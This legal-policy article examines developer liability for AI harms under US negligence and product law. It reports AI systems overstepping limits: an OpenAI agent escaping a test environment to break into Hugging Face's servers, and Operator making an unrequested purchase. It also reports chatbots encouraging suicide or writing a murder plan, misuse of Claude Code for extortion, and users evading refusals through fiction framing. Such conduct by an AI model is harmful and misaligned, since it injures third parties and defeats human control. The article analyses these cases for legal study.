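# Developer liability for harms caused by AI systems, and how a state frontier-model law shapes later regulation

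## What developer liability means and who stands between a model and a victim

Developer liability is the legal responsibility of a company that trains an AI model for deaths, injuries and losses that the model contributes to. In the United States it rests mostly on tort law, which lets injured people sue for civil wrongs other than breach of contract, along with a small but growing set of AI statutes. Courts have only begun to work out how the old rules apply to AI. The first large group of tort suits over general-purpose models is a few years old at most, and many of the complaints concern chatbots and suicide. How judges would rule after a large cyberattack or a financial crash is still mostly a matter of scholarly debate.

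A real crime shows why the question is hard. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), a criminal used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services, and extort them. The criminal had Claude Code scout networks, harvest credentials, break in, choose which files to copy, and use the stolen financial records to work out how much ransom to demand. The criminal threatened to publish the data rather than lock it. The Japan Times (2025) reported demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, though Anthropic said some were higher. After discovering the operation, Anthropic banned the accounts, built a new automated screen for similar activity and passed technical details to the authorities.

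Suppose instead that the criminal had reached the model through another company's app, and that one of the victims was a hospital network that had to turn patients away. A court could order the criminal to pay, but the criminal may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. It could also look to the app company, which accepted the criminal as a customer, or to the developer, which trained the model and sold access to it. If the hospital neglected its own security, patients whose records leaked might sue it as well. Each of these parties can blame another, and the developer is the furthest from the injury and probably the richest.

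### From training to injury

The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes how a model gets from its developer to the public. The developer collects a vast amount of text and obtains computing power, usually from a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output, until the model predicts the next piece of text well. Further training makes the model better at following instructions, reasoning through problems and using tools, and makes it refuse certain requests. Programmers don't write the model's behaviour line by line as they do with ordinary software, so when something goes wrong there may be no faulty instruction for a plaintiff to identify.

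The developer then decides how to release the model, which largely determines what it can do afterwards. In a closed release, people use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it requests. The developer keeps the weights and can watch for suspicious use, check customers' identities, correct the model and cut people off. In an open-weight release, anyone can download, run and alter the weights, and the developer cannot recall them. A developer can also choose an intermediate arrangement, as Anthropic did when it gave one model with strong hacking abilities to selected parties, including operators of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely.

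A deployer is a business that offers or uses a product built on someone else's model. It writes standing instructions for the model, may train it further on its own examples, and connects it to other software, such as a payment system or a patient database. The user then works with the model as the deployer has set it up. The person harmed may be that user or a stranger, like the hospital's patient, who never chose the product or accepted its terms of service. Downstream harm is injury or loss that occurs after a model has left its developer's hands, and most of the difficult cases involve it.

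The chain can also cross borders. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical advice chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local firm's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. A patient would have to find out which country's law applies before arguing that the developer is responsible.

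*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats an AI product as a stack of layers, from computing power up to the records of what the system did, and proposes assigning liability for a failure to whoever controls the layer that failed. Under this proposal, naming a downstream business as the system's owner would not make it responsible for layers it cannot control. This is sensible but incomplete, because control is often shared. For example, a deployer that retrains a closed model through the developer's API changes the model's behaviour, but the developer can still switch the model off. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues more generally that the lines between participants in the supply of general-purpose AI are often blurry, which makes it harder and costlier to divide responsibility among them.

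### Five ways harm arises

The simplest case to describe is malfunction, where a model behaves badly although nobody intended it to. Some malfunctions are trivial, as when OpenAI's Operator agent bought $31 worth of eggs on a user's credit card without being told to. Ramakrishnan discusses two serious ones: a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, and another that endorses a psychotic man's belief that his mother is conspiring to kill him, after which he kills her. Plaintiffs in California have made similar allegations of both kinds against OpenAI.

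Misuse is different because the model may work as well as its developer hoped. The skills that let a criminal break into a hospital's network also let the hospital's security staff find the weakness first. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users get round the refusals by, for instance, presenting a request as fiction or as an authorised safety test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found flaws in the safeguards of every system it examined. Since a developer cannot promise to prevent misuse, the question is how much prevention a court should expect. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* reports a general aversion to holding the makers of general-purpose systems liable for downstream harms when those systems have substantial lawful uses, which gives developers an initial advantage.

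Someone who alters a model also stands between its developer and a victim. A person with modest technical skill can download an open-weight model and train away its safeguards, and the harm then comes from a version the developer never made. The developer will object that it should not be liable for someone else's changes, but it knows when it releases the weights that the safeguards are easy to remove. A court might also consider the benefits of open release, since independent researchers need access to weights for some kinds of safety research. A customer can also remove safeguards from a closed model through an API, but in that case the developer has a chance to notice and revoke access.

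A model's weights are computer files that a dishonest employee or a hostile government's hackers could steal without the developer ever deciding to release them. The thief has no contract with the developer and the developer has sold nothing, so any complaint against the developer has to be about how it guarded the files. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should take this risk as seriously as the risk of a careless release.

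Finally, a model can do damage while its own developer is using it. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. No deployer or outside user was involved. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office writes in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, whereas Boone describes an escape from a test. The difference could matter a good deal because some liability rules depend on a sale or distribution, and a test inside the company is neither. Internal use is likely to grow. Developers already run their strongest models in-house to speed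 up research and check other models, and Ramakrishnan thinks they might one day use them to trade on financial markets.

The five can overlap. For example, the hospital's attacker might be running an altered copy of stolen weights, and a plaintiff could then argue that the developer was at fault in two ways.

### Who can sue, and for what

A person who wins a tort case normally receives damages, which are money meant to make up for the loss. A civil penalty is paid to the state for breaking a statute and need not match what anyone lost. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is seeking both in a ten-count complaint it filed against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The state wants civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and disgorgement (giving up money made through wrongdoing).

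The Florida Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the damages would be on behalf of Florida's people. State prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading chat logs between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. A criminal case differs from a civil lawsuit because its purpose is punishment and the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

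Private people can sue as well. In tort, the plaintiff is usually the injured person or, after a death, the family or the estate. Some statutes also let injured people sue, through a provision called a private right of action, while others leave enforcement to officials. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots includes a private right of action for certain injuries. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, is a disclosure law. It requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it does not settle who pays if someone gets hurt.

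The common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case, applies to a new technology even before any legislature has acted. Legislatures can add to it or cut it back. California, for example, has barred defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously.

Tort law is also mainly state law, so a developer with customers nationwide faces fifty versions of it. Federal courts hear some of the cases but generally apply the state's rules. In 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida let *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, go forward, and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. A settlement pays the plaintiff but leaves no appeals ruling to guide later courts. Congress could replace the states' rules with its own, which lawyers call preemption, or add a federal right to sue on top of them, as the proposed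 AI LEAD Act would.

Three kinds of liability recur in these disputes. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Product liability is makers' and sellers' liability for harm caused by a defective product. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant was careless. Florida's complaint pleads both negligence and strict liability, as lawyers do when they are unsure which will succeed. Ramakrishnan reads existing law to mean that only negligence clearly applies to AI developers so far.

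### Paying after harm and regulating before it

The two main purposes of liability are to compensate people who have suffered a loss and to deter harm. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the potential harms from AI fall on third parties, while a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. Unless developers have to pay for those harms, they have less financial reason to be careful.

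Compensation and deterrence don't always require the same result. If Anthropic could not reasonably have done more to stop the extortionist, making it pay would still help the hospital, but it would not make the next developer more careful, only more likely to charge more or hesitate to offer the tool. Insurance can also affect the two purposes differently. Tran notes that insurers are trying out policies for losses from chatbot errors, and that these can pay victims without anyone having to determine who was at fault. That helps victims, but the effect on deterrence depends on whether careless developers pay higher premiums.

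Regulation can require tests, security measures or incident reports before anybody has been hurt, and officials can enforce those requirements without waiting for a victim. The European Union's AI Act is mostly of this kind. But lawmakers have to know what to require, which is difficult when legislation takes years and models improve from month to month. Bengio and colleagues add that testing before release cannot reveal every way in which a model will fail. A lawsuit doesn't depend on anyone predicting the harm, since it has already happened. But it comes late, and it achieves little if the defendant cannot pay or the plaintiff cannot prove what went wrong.

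Liability can also discourage developers from investigating the dangers of their own models, because an investigation creates documents that a plaintiff may later show to a jury. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing because the public depends on these same companies to discover the risks. Although his article defends negligence law, this problem leads him to conclude that liability alone is inadequate and that regulation before harm occurs is urgently necessary. He would keep tort law as a backstop, since regulators may lack expertise or fall under the industry's influence. Lawmakers can combine the two approaches, as California's legislature tried to do in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

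A lawsuit can sometimes serve as regulation. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion on November 16, 2026, mainly to change what the company does next. Boone reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls OpenAI a public nuisance, the legal term for something that endangers or obstructs the public at large. He asks the court to order changes in its business practices and take away profits from the risky ones. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports Bonta's view that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security. OpenAI answers that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the state has singled it out. That may be true, but it is not a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless at once. If Bonta wins, a judge in San Francisco will be setting safety requirements for a frontier developer, which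 a legislature or an agency would normally do.

Bengio and colleagues leave open whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. They note that AI companies are already subject to tort, criminal and contract law, under which victims can seek compensation, but they raise practical doubts. It is hard to trace an injury to a particular design choice, partly because developers do not publish full information about how they manage risk and researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. Responsibility is also spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users, and agents increasingly act with less human oversight.

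Their report appeared in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face intrusion. That case avoids one of these difficulties because nobody stood between OpenAI's agent and the company it broke into. Tracing the harm is still difficult. OpenAI has published technical and independent reports on what happened, but a plaintiff suing for negligence would have to show what OpenAI should have done differently, and would need its internal records to do so.

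## Proving that a developer was negligent

A plaintiff suing a developer for negligence must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach was a factual cause of her injury. She must also prove that the link between breach and injury is close enough for a court to hold the developer responsible (proximate cause), and that the injury is of a kind that courts compensate. She has to show that each of these five elements is more likely than not, and she loses if she fails on any one. A judge decides whether there was a duty. A jury normally decides the other questions, unless the evidence is so weak that the judge ends the case first. Most viable tort claims settle, so a plaintiff whose case looks likely to reach a jury is already in a strong position.

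Lawyers know these rules well, but until recently they had hardly applied them to general-purpose AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) found little if any case law on companies that build general-purpose models. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer from the American research organisation RAND, explained to developers and policymakers what liability AI companies might face and how they might reduce it.

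### Duty

Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. The duty applies even without a contract, so a hospital patient can sue a developer whose product she has never used if the developer could foresee a risk to people like her. California's SB 1047 would have put a duty of reasonable care for developers into statute, but courts can hear negligence claims without such a statute, as Lawfare pointed out while the bill was pending.

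Judges make exceptions, often to protect ordinary business. The Third Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law that American judges often consult, gives the example of a roadside display so eye-catching that drivers look at it and crash. Courts have also ruled that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. The harm is foreseeable in both cases, but businesses would find it hard to sell anything if every such accident led to a jury trial. A developer can make the same argument about much of what its model does. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet, and he finds it implausible that the developer should be liable simply for releasing the model. He also rejects the view, which he attributes to some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse.

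It is less clear whether a developer must act on what it learns about a user. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier banned the shooter's ChatGPT account because of its contents, but the shooter opened a second one. Victims, their families and the province are suing OpenAI in California. The province alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

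OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), it argued on December 7 that it had no duty to alert the police because it is not in the position of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. This argument relies on an old rule that people must take care not to create dangers but usually have no duty to protect strangers from others. California's supreme court made an exception for therapists in 1976 because of their special relationship with their patients. The plaintiffs can ask for a similar exception, or they can try to show that ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely, which would bring the case under the general duty not to create dangers. That may be why the two sides are also arguing over whether updates in late 2025 made violent content easier to get.

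### Breach and the Hand formula

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as an inequality. A barge had broken loose with nobody aboard, and Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept someone there. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Omitting the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Most precautions reduce a risk without eliminating it, so in practice P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of an accident.

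Suppose a developer could spend $40 million on further testing before a release, and the testing would cut the chance of a $30 billion harm from 0.5% to 0.3%. The expected harm would fall from $150 million to $90 million. Omitting the tests is a breach because they would prevent $60 million of expected harm for $40 million. If they cut the chance only to 0.4%, they would prevent $30 million of expected harm, which is less than they cost, and the developer could reasonably skip them.

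Hand's formula applies to each additional precaution separately. In an example about bankruptcy, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer choosing between safety programmes that cost $10 million, $50 million and $200 million and leave a 1%, 0.5% and 0.1% chance, respectively, of a $200 billion catastrophe. Moving from the cheapest programme to the middle one costs another $40 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm. Moving to the most expensive costs another $150 million and prevents a further $800 million. The formula therefore requires the developer to buy the most expensive programme. When potential losses are this large, it will usually require any precaution that substantially reduces the risk.

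The burden of a precaution includes the loss to users as well as the developer's own spending. A model that refuses to discuss safe doses of a common medicine may protect a few people who would harm themselves, but it also withholds the answer from everyone who needs it. A court can count that loss against the precaution.

This calculation requires knowing the probabilities. Nobody has accident statistics for a model that has never been released, and honest experts can differ about the risk by a factor of ten or more. Suppose one expert testifies that testing would have cut the risk from 5% to 3%. If that's right, testing would have prevented $600 million of expected harm. If another expert is right that the risk would have fallen from 0.05% to 0.03%, the figure is $6 million, and spending $40 million on testing looks wasteful. The jury can use the formula to compare the cost of testing with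 the harm it would have prevented, but not to decide which expert to believe. California's standard jury instruction contains no equation, and jurors who follow it consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who prefers strict liability, argues that negligence claims fail when nobody can predict or prevent the harmful behaviour with current science, because no court can name the precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 case in which Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He has found no AI developer that answered a complaint about dangerous model behaviour by saying that the behaviour was impossible to predict; developers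 say instead that they took reasonable precautions. He is right in principle, but the drug case is of limited help to a plaintiff who says that a frontier model should never have been released, because the plaintiff has to weigh the model's risk against its usefulness to millions of people.

### Custom, statutes and the developer's own plan

Because the numbers are so uncertain, much of the argument over breach will be about what standard to judge the developer by. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* attributes lawyers' past difficulty with software negligence claims partly to the lack of a clear standard of care. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, worry that a system's autonomy obscures what the people behind it could foresee, and propose that courts examine its safety architecture as a proxy for the care they took. Ramakrishnan is less worried about opacity, because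 courts already judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and fatality rates, and judge human mistakes without understanding the brain.

Industry custom is the most familiar benchmark for reasonable care. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. If every other leading lab runs a certain test before release, the one that doesn't will have trouble explaining why. Following custom is weaker evidence of reasonable care, and a developer that does so can still be found negligent. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them.

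A statute can settle the question of breach. If the defendant broke a safety law, and legislators meant that law to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm she suffered, many courts treat the violation as negligence in itself, or negligence per se. Others treat it as evidence of negligence, and California presumes negligence but lets the defendant rebut the presumption. The new state disclosure laws are hard to use this way. A developer that fails to publish a safety plan has broken the law, but the victim of a cyberattack would have to explain how publication would have prevented the attack. A statute that required a particular safeguard would be much easier to use. Complying with a statute doesn't clear the developer unless the legislature says so, because courts usually treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care.

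The published plan may help a plaintiff more than the law that required it. If a developer has promised to run a test before each release, it will struggle to claim that it didn't know about the risk or couldn't afford the test. In a similar claim, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, alleges in its complaint that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google model, and that Sam Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

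A company that breaks its own plan isn't automatically negligent, since it may have promised more than reasonable care requires. If courts held otherwise, lawyers would advise developers to promise as little as possible. A developer that kept to its plan can use that in its defence, as OpenAI does in the Raine case by pointing to its testing and its published safety scorecard. A jury may still find the plan inadequate.

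### Factual cause

In the example of the developer that should have spent $40 million on testing, the plaintiff has proved breach, but she must also prove that the missing tests caused her injury, and on the same numbers she loses. Testing would have cut the chance of harm from 0.5% to 0.3%, preventing 40% of the disasters that happen without it. That means there is a 40% chance that the breach made a difference, and she needs more than 50%. She also loses if the jury believes the expert who gave higher risk estimates, because a cut from 5% to 3% gives the same 40%.

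Weil makes a similar objection without the numbers. Besides showing that the model caused the injury and that the developer tested too little, the plaintiff has to show that more testing would have led the developer to add a safeguard or withhold the model. The model's opacity makes that hard to prove.

Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rules on causation when the breach is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of a drug. The court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain made no attempt to rescue a sailor who had gone overboard, possibly more than five hours before anyone missed him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but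 the court ordered the shipowner to pay full damages. These cases would help the plaintiff with the 40% chance only if her judge chose to follow them and she had strong evidence of carelessness.

Defendants will also offer other explanations for the injury. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He would have to show that he would otherwise have seen a doctor sooner and that earlier treatment would have helped. In its answer in the Raine case, OpenAI says the boy was already mentally ill. A developer whose model helped a hacker can argue that the hacker would have used a rival's model instead, and this argument becomes more persuasive as more companies build equally capable models.

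Some victims will never get to argue negligence because they won't know which developer to sue. Someone whose bank password is stolen may not find out that AI was involved, let alone which model. A developer that provides access through an API may have logs of the conversation, but the developer of an open-weight model receives no record when a criminal runs it on their own computer.

### When somebody else commits the crime

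Even if a developer's carelessness contributed to an injury, a court may decide that a third party's crime broke the chain of causation. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts increasingly ask whether the crime was foreseeable. If it wasn't, the developer is normally not liable; if it was, a jury can decide whether the developer took adequate care. Frontier developers may find it hard to argue that a serious crime was unforeseeable, because they have publicly acknowledged that people may use their models to commit such crimes.

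Courts also recognise that a crime should not excuse a defendant who failed to take a precaution meant to prevent that very crime. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for killing him and getting away with it. If that is true, OpenAI could hardly argue that the murder was unforeseeable. The coding tutor is different because the novice's lessons might have given no sign of a theft.

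What the developer knew about the particular user is therefore important. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had already banned the shooter's account, and its motion in that case relies more on the argument that it had no duty to warn.

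Even a foreseeable crime doesn't always lead to liability. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from claims over shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be socially harmful or too hard to administer. Other states have taken a different approach, and AI developers may face the same variation. Their position is probably weaker when someone steals a model's weights. According to Ramakrishnan, courts often allow claims against someone who failed to secure a dangerous object, at least when the harm was severe and highly foreseeable.

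If the model acts by itself, no third party complicates the case. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined researchers asking a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought the company could be liable for poor containment. In 2026, OpenAI's agent broke out of a test.

### Losses that courts will not compensate

Negligence law centers on death, bodily injury and property damage. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements of the Law, began a project on AI liability in October 2024. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* says the project will concentrate on those physical harms. Many of the losses AI causes are of other kinds.

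Pure economic loss is money lost without injury to the plaintiff's body or property. If a cyberattack shuts down a payment network, thousands of shops may lose a day's sales, but they usually can't recover from a company whose carelessness let the attack happen. Judges worry that such claims would have no natural limit and could be far out of proportion to the fault. They are cautious about emotional injury for similar reasons, and because it is harder to verify. A plaintiff can usually recover for distress that follows from a physical injury, but can recover for distress alone only in limited situations, such as when she narrowly escaped being hurt.

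These limits matter for the extortion campaign that Anthropic discovered. A patient who was physically harmed because a hospital had to turn her away could sue for her injuries. The organisations that faced ransom demands would have a harder time suing, because they stood to lose mostly money and confidentiality.

Ramakrishnan thinks current law wrongly leaves some victims without a remedy, a gap he calls a remedial black hole. In one of his two examples, a negligently built sales agent defrauds a customer. In the other, a chatbot holds highly sexualised conversations with a child, who suffers severe distress. A human who did either could be liable for an intentional wrong. But the model is not a legal person, and the developer did not intend the harm and had no duty to take care against that type of loss, so nobody has to compensate the victim.

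### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence and his two reforms

Most scholars who have written about AI liability want to replace negligence with something stricter or more specialised. Ramakrishnan would keep it as the main doctrine because frontier models have so many uses and can cause harm in so many ways. The duty of care doesn't depend on a sale, so it covers models that are stolen, tested internally or downloaded for free. Courts can also consider benefits that the developer isn't paid for, such as a correct diagnosis or a security flaw that a defender finds first. If a developer had to pay for every harm that followed from a useful answer, it would have a reason to make its models refuse too much. If negligence claims also threaten to have that effect, judges can dismiss the weak ones early.

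Ramakrishnan's first reform would close the gap in liability for economic and emotional losses. Courts would recognise a duty to take care not to release an AI agent that does things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. The defrauded customer could then sue for her money, and the child for her distress, but both would still have to prove that the developer was careless. Limiting the duty to such conduct seems sensible, because it allows claims for these losses only when the model has behaved very badly. But fraud requires an intention to deceive, so a court would have to decide what counts as intent in a machine. One possible answer is Mukherjee and Chang's proposal to treat a system's observable goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent. Ramakrishnan also suggests that the duty could depend on whether the model violated clear expectations of safety.

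The other reform would make breach easier to prove. If a chatbot encouraged a family's son to kill himself, the family may well find evidence of carelessness eventually, but the search is expensive, and the prospect of it lowers the settlement they can get. Under the proposed malfunction rule, showing that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way would be enough for the judge to let the jury decide breach. The jury could, but wouldn't have to, find for the family on that issue without expert testimony about how the developer trained or tested the model. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Under either version, the family would still need to prove causation and injury.

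Courts have long drawn a similar inference from accidents that rarely happen without negligence. The doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur*, goes back to an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to define a malfunction, including behaviour that would be a crime if a human did it and behaviour that contradicts the developer's stated intentions. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis would not count as a malfunction.

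A single bad conversation is weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel, because a chatbot may hold billions of conversations, and even a developer that tested it very carefully might fail to prevent one appalling reply in ten million. This is a reason to prefer the milder version of the rule, which lets the developer show the jury how rare the failure was.

Other scholars object that plaintiffs will uncover less about how companies behave if they don't have to investigate. Ramakrishnan thinks it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. He adds that plaintiffs will still look for evidence of wrongdoing because it raises the damages, and the detailed allegations in the Raine complaint support this prediction.

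### The incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from investigating risks, because plaintiffs can use the findings as evidence. A test that reveals a danger can help a plaintiff prove that the model causes that kind of harm. It can also prove that the company knew of the danger, which may expose the company to punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish. He notes that the same problem arises in lawsuits over toxic chemicals. But regulators can demand information about risks from makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods, and he sees no comparable regime for frontier AI.

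The Tumbler Ridge case shows how liability can discourage developers from reviewing users' conversations. OpenAI staff reviewed the shooter's conversations, which is why the province can allege that the company's leaders ignored a warning. Without that review, OpenAI could have said that it couldn't have known, as it does about Florida State.

But records can also protect a developer. In its motion, OpenAI relies on the shooter's chat history, which it says contains more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 recommendations to seek professional help. Ignorance isn't a complete defence either, because a jury can find that a reasonable developer would have run the test. But the plaintiff then has to show what the test would have found, and has no results to rely on because the developer chose not to run it.

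Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but Ramakrishnan doubts that it would solve this problem. Evidence that the company knew of a danger would still increase punitive damages, and evidence of causation would become even more damaging to the developer. In his example, a company choosing between open weights and an API has a selfish reason to choose open weights, because misuse is then harder to trace. Under negligence, the company at least has to consider that a jury might find that choice careless.

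Developers still disclose some alarming results despite the risk of liability. In June 2026, while already facing numerous lawsuits, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. But published reports can't establish how many tests companies decided not to run.

The most promising response is for the law to require certain tests and records, so that a developer could no longer avoid creating damaging evidence by doing nothing. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes a system of safety documentation for frontier AI that borrows from nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. A developer could still choose easy tests or write uninformative reports, so Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating the risks properly.

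## Treating an AI model as a defective product

In a product liability case, the jury judges the product the developer released, rather than the developer's conduct as in a negligence case. A family that cannot show who at the company was careless may therefore still win by showing that the company's chatbot was defective. American courts developed this area of law around cars, power tools and medicines. Since the 1960s, most states have held commercial sellers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. Injured people can sue even if they did not buy the product, but they must prove that the defect caused the injury, and courts restrict claims for purely financial losses.

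### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a hairline crack in one bottle out of a batch. The maker is liable even if its quality control was excellent. This category poorly fits a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself, because the model that wrote the reply is the same as every other copy. His family could argue that the developer's published policies describe the intended design and that a reply contradicting them is a defect. The developer would answer that the weights are exactly what its training produced, so any flaw is in the design. Adam Raine's parents don't plead a manufacturing defect. Their strict liability claims in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* cover only design and warnings.

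A design defect is present in every copy of a product, and courts use two tests to identify one. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe in foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. A parent whose child uses a chatbot for homework surely doesn't expect it to praise a suicide plan. The developer could reply that ordinary people have no settled expectations about how a language model will handle months of conversation with someone in distress. That reply could succeed in California, whose supreme court limited the test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to designs that jurors can judge from everyday experience.

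The other test weighs the design's risks against its usefulness. In many states the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version the company could have built at an acceptable cost. California's rule is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff who proves that the design caused the injury can shift the burden to the company, which must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps people suing AI developers, because proving a design defect would otherwise require a great deal of inside information.

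A developer could change the design of a chatbot that encourages self-harm by making it end the conversation when a user describes a plan, connect the user to a person, or stop bringing up intimate details from earlier chats. It could also train the model to agree with users less. The Raines allege that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If that is true, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that blocking these conversations was technically impossible.

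However, a filter would also block some conversations by mistake. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If each had one conversation a week, a filter that wrongly ended one in 10,000 would cut off 70,000 a week, including some with people the chatbot was helping. A jury might still think the filter worthwhile, but it would also want to know whether the filter would have saved this particular user. Experts could run the recorded conversation through a modified model many times, but they could not know how the user would have answered different replies.

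This comparison of costs and benefits is close to Hand's formula for negligence, so "strict" liability for design is less strict than it sounds. A plaintiff's main advantage is that she doesn't have to show which employees knew about the problem or why they failed to fix it.

A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning about a foreseeable danger. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes warns parents about wrong answers, but not about emotional dependence. The plaintiff must also show that a better warning would have changed what happened. That is plausible if a parent would have kept a child off the app, but less plausible if the user was an adult already in crisis. A warning to the user would not protect the victims of a shooting the user was planning.

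### Whether software is a product

None of these tests applies unless the chatbot is a product. The Third Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, but it also covers things like electricity when they are distributed and used in a similar way. Software is not tangible, and a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can argue that it provides a service. Service providers usually must take reasonable care but are not strictly liable. OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The European Union's new Product Liability Directive removes this doubt by expressly including software.

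The plaintiffs' best answer is that the reasons for product liability apply to chatbots too. The company sells the same design to millions of people who cannot inspect it, and it can spread the cost of injuries across its customers. But a chatbot's output is mostly words, and courts have been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable for the book's contents. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which can count as products because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that faulty software might be treated the same way as charts.

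A single conversation with an AI model can resemble both a book and a tool. The San Francisco Focal describes a suit over the death of Mathias Habib, who was 15. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers, as a book might, and that it helped the boy schedule social media posts to appear after his death, which is closer to what a tool does.

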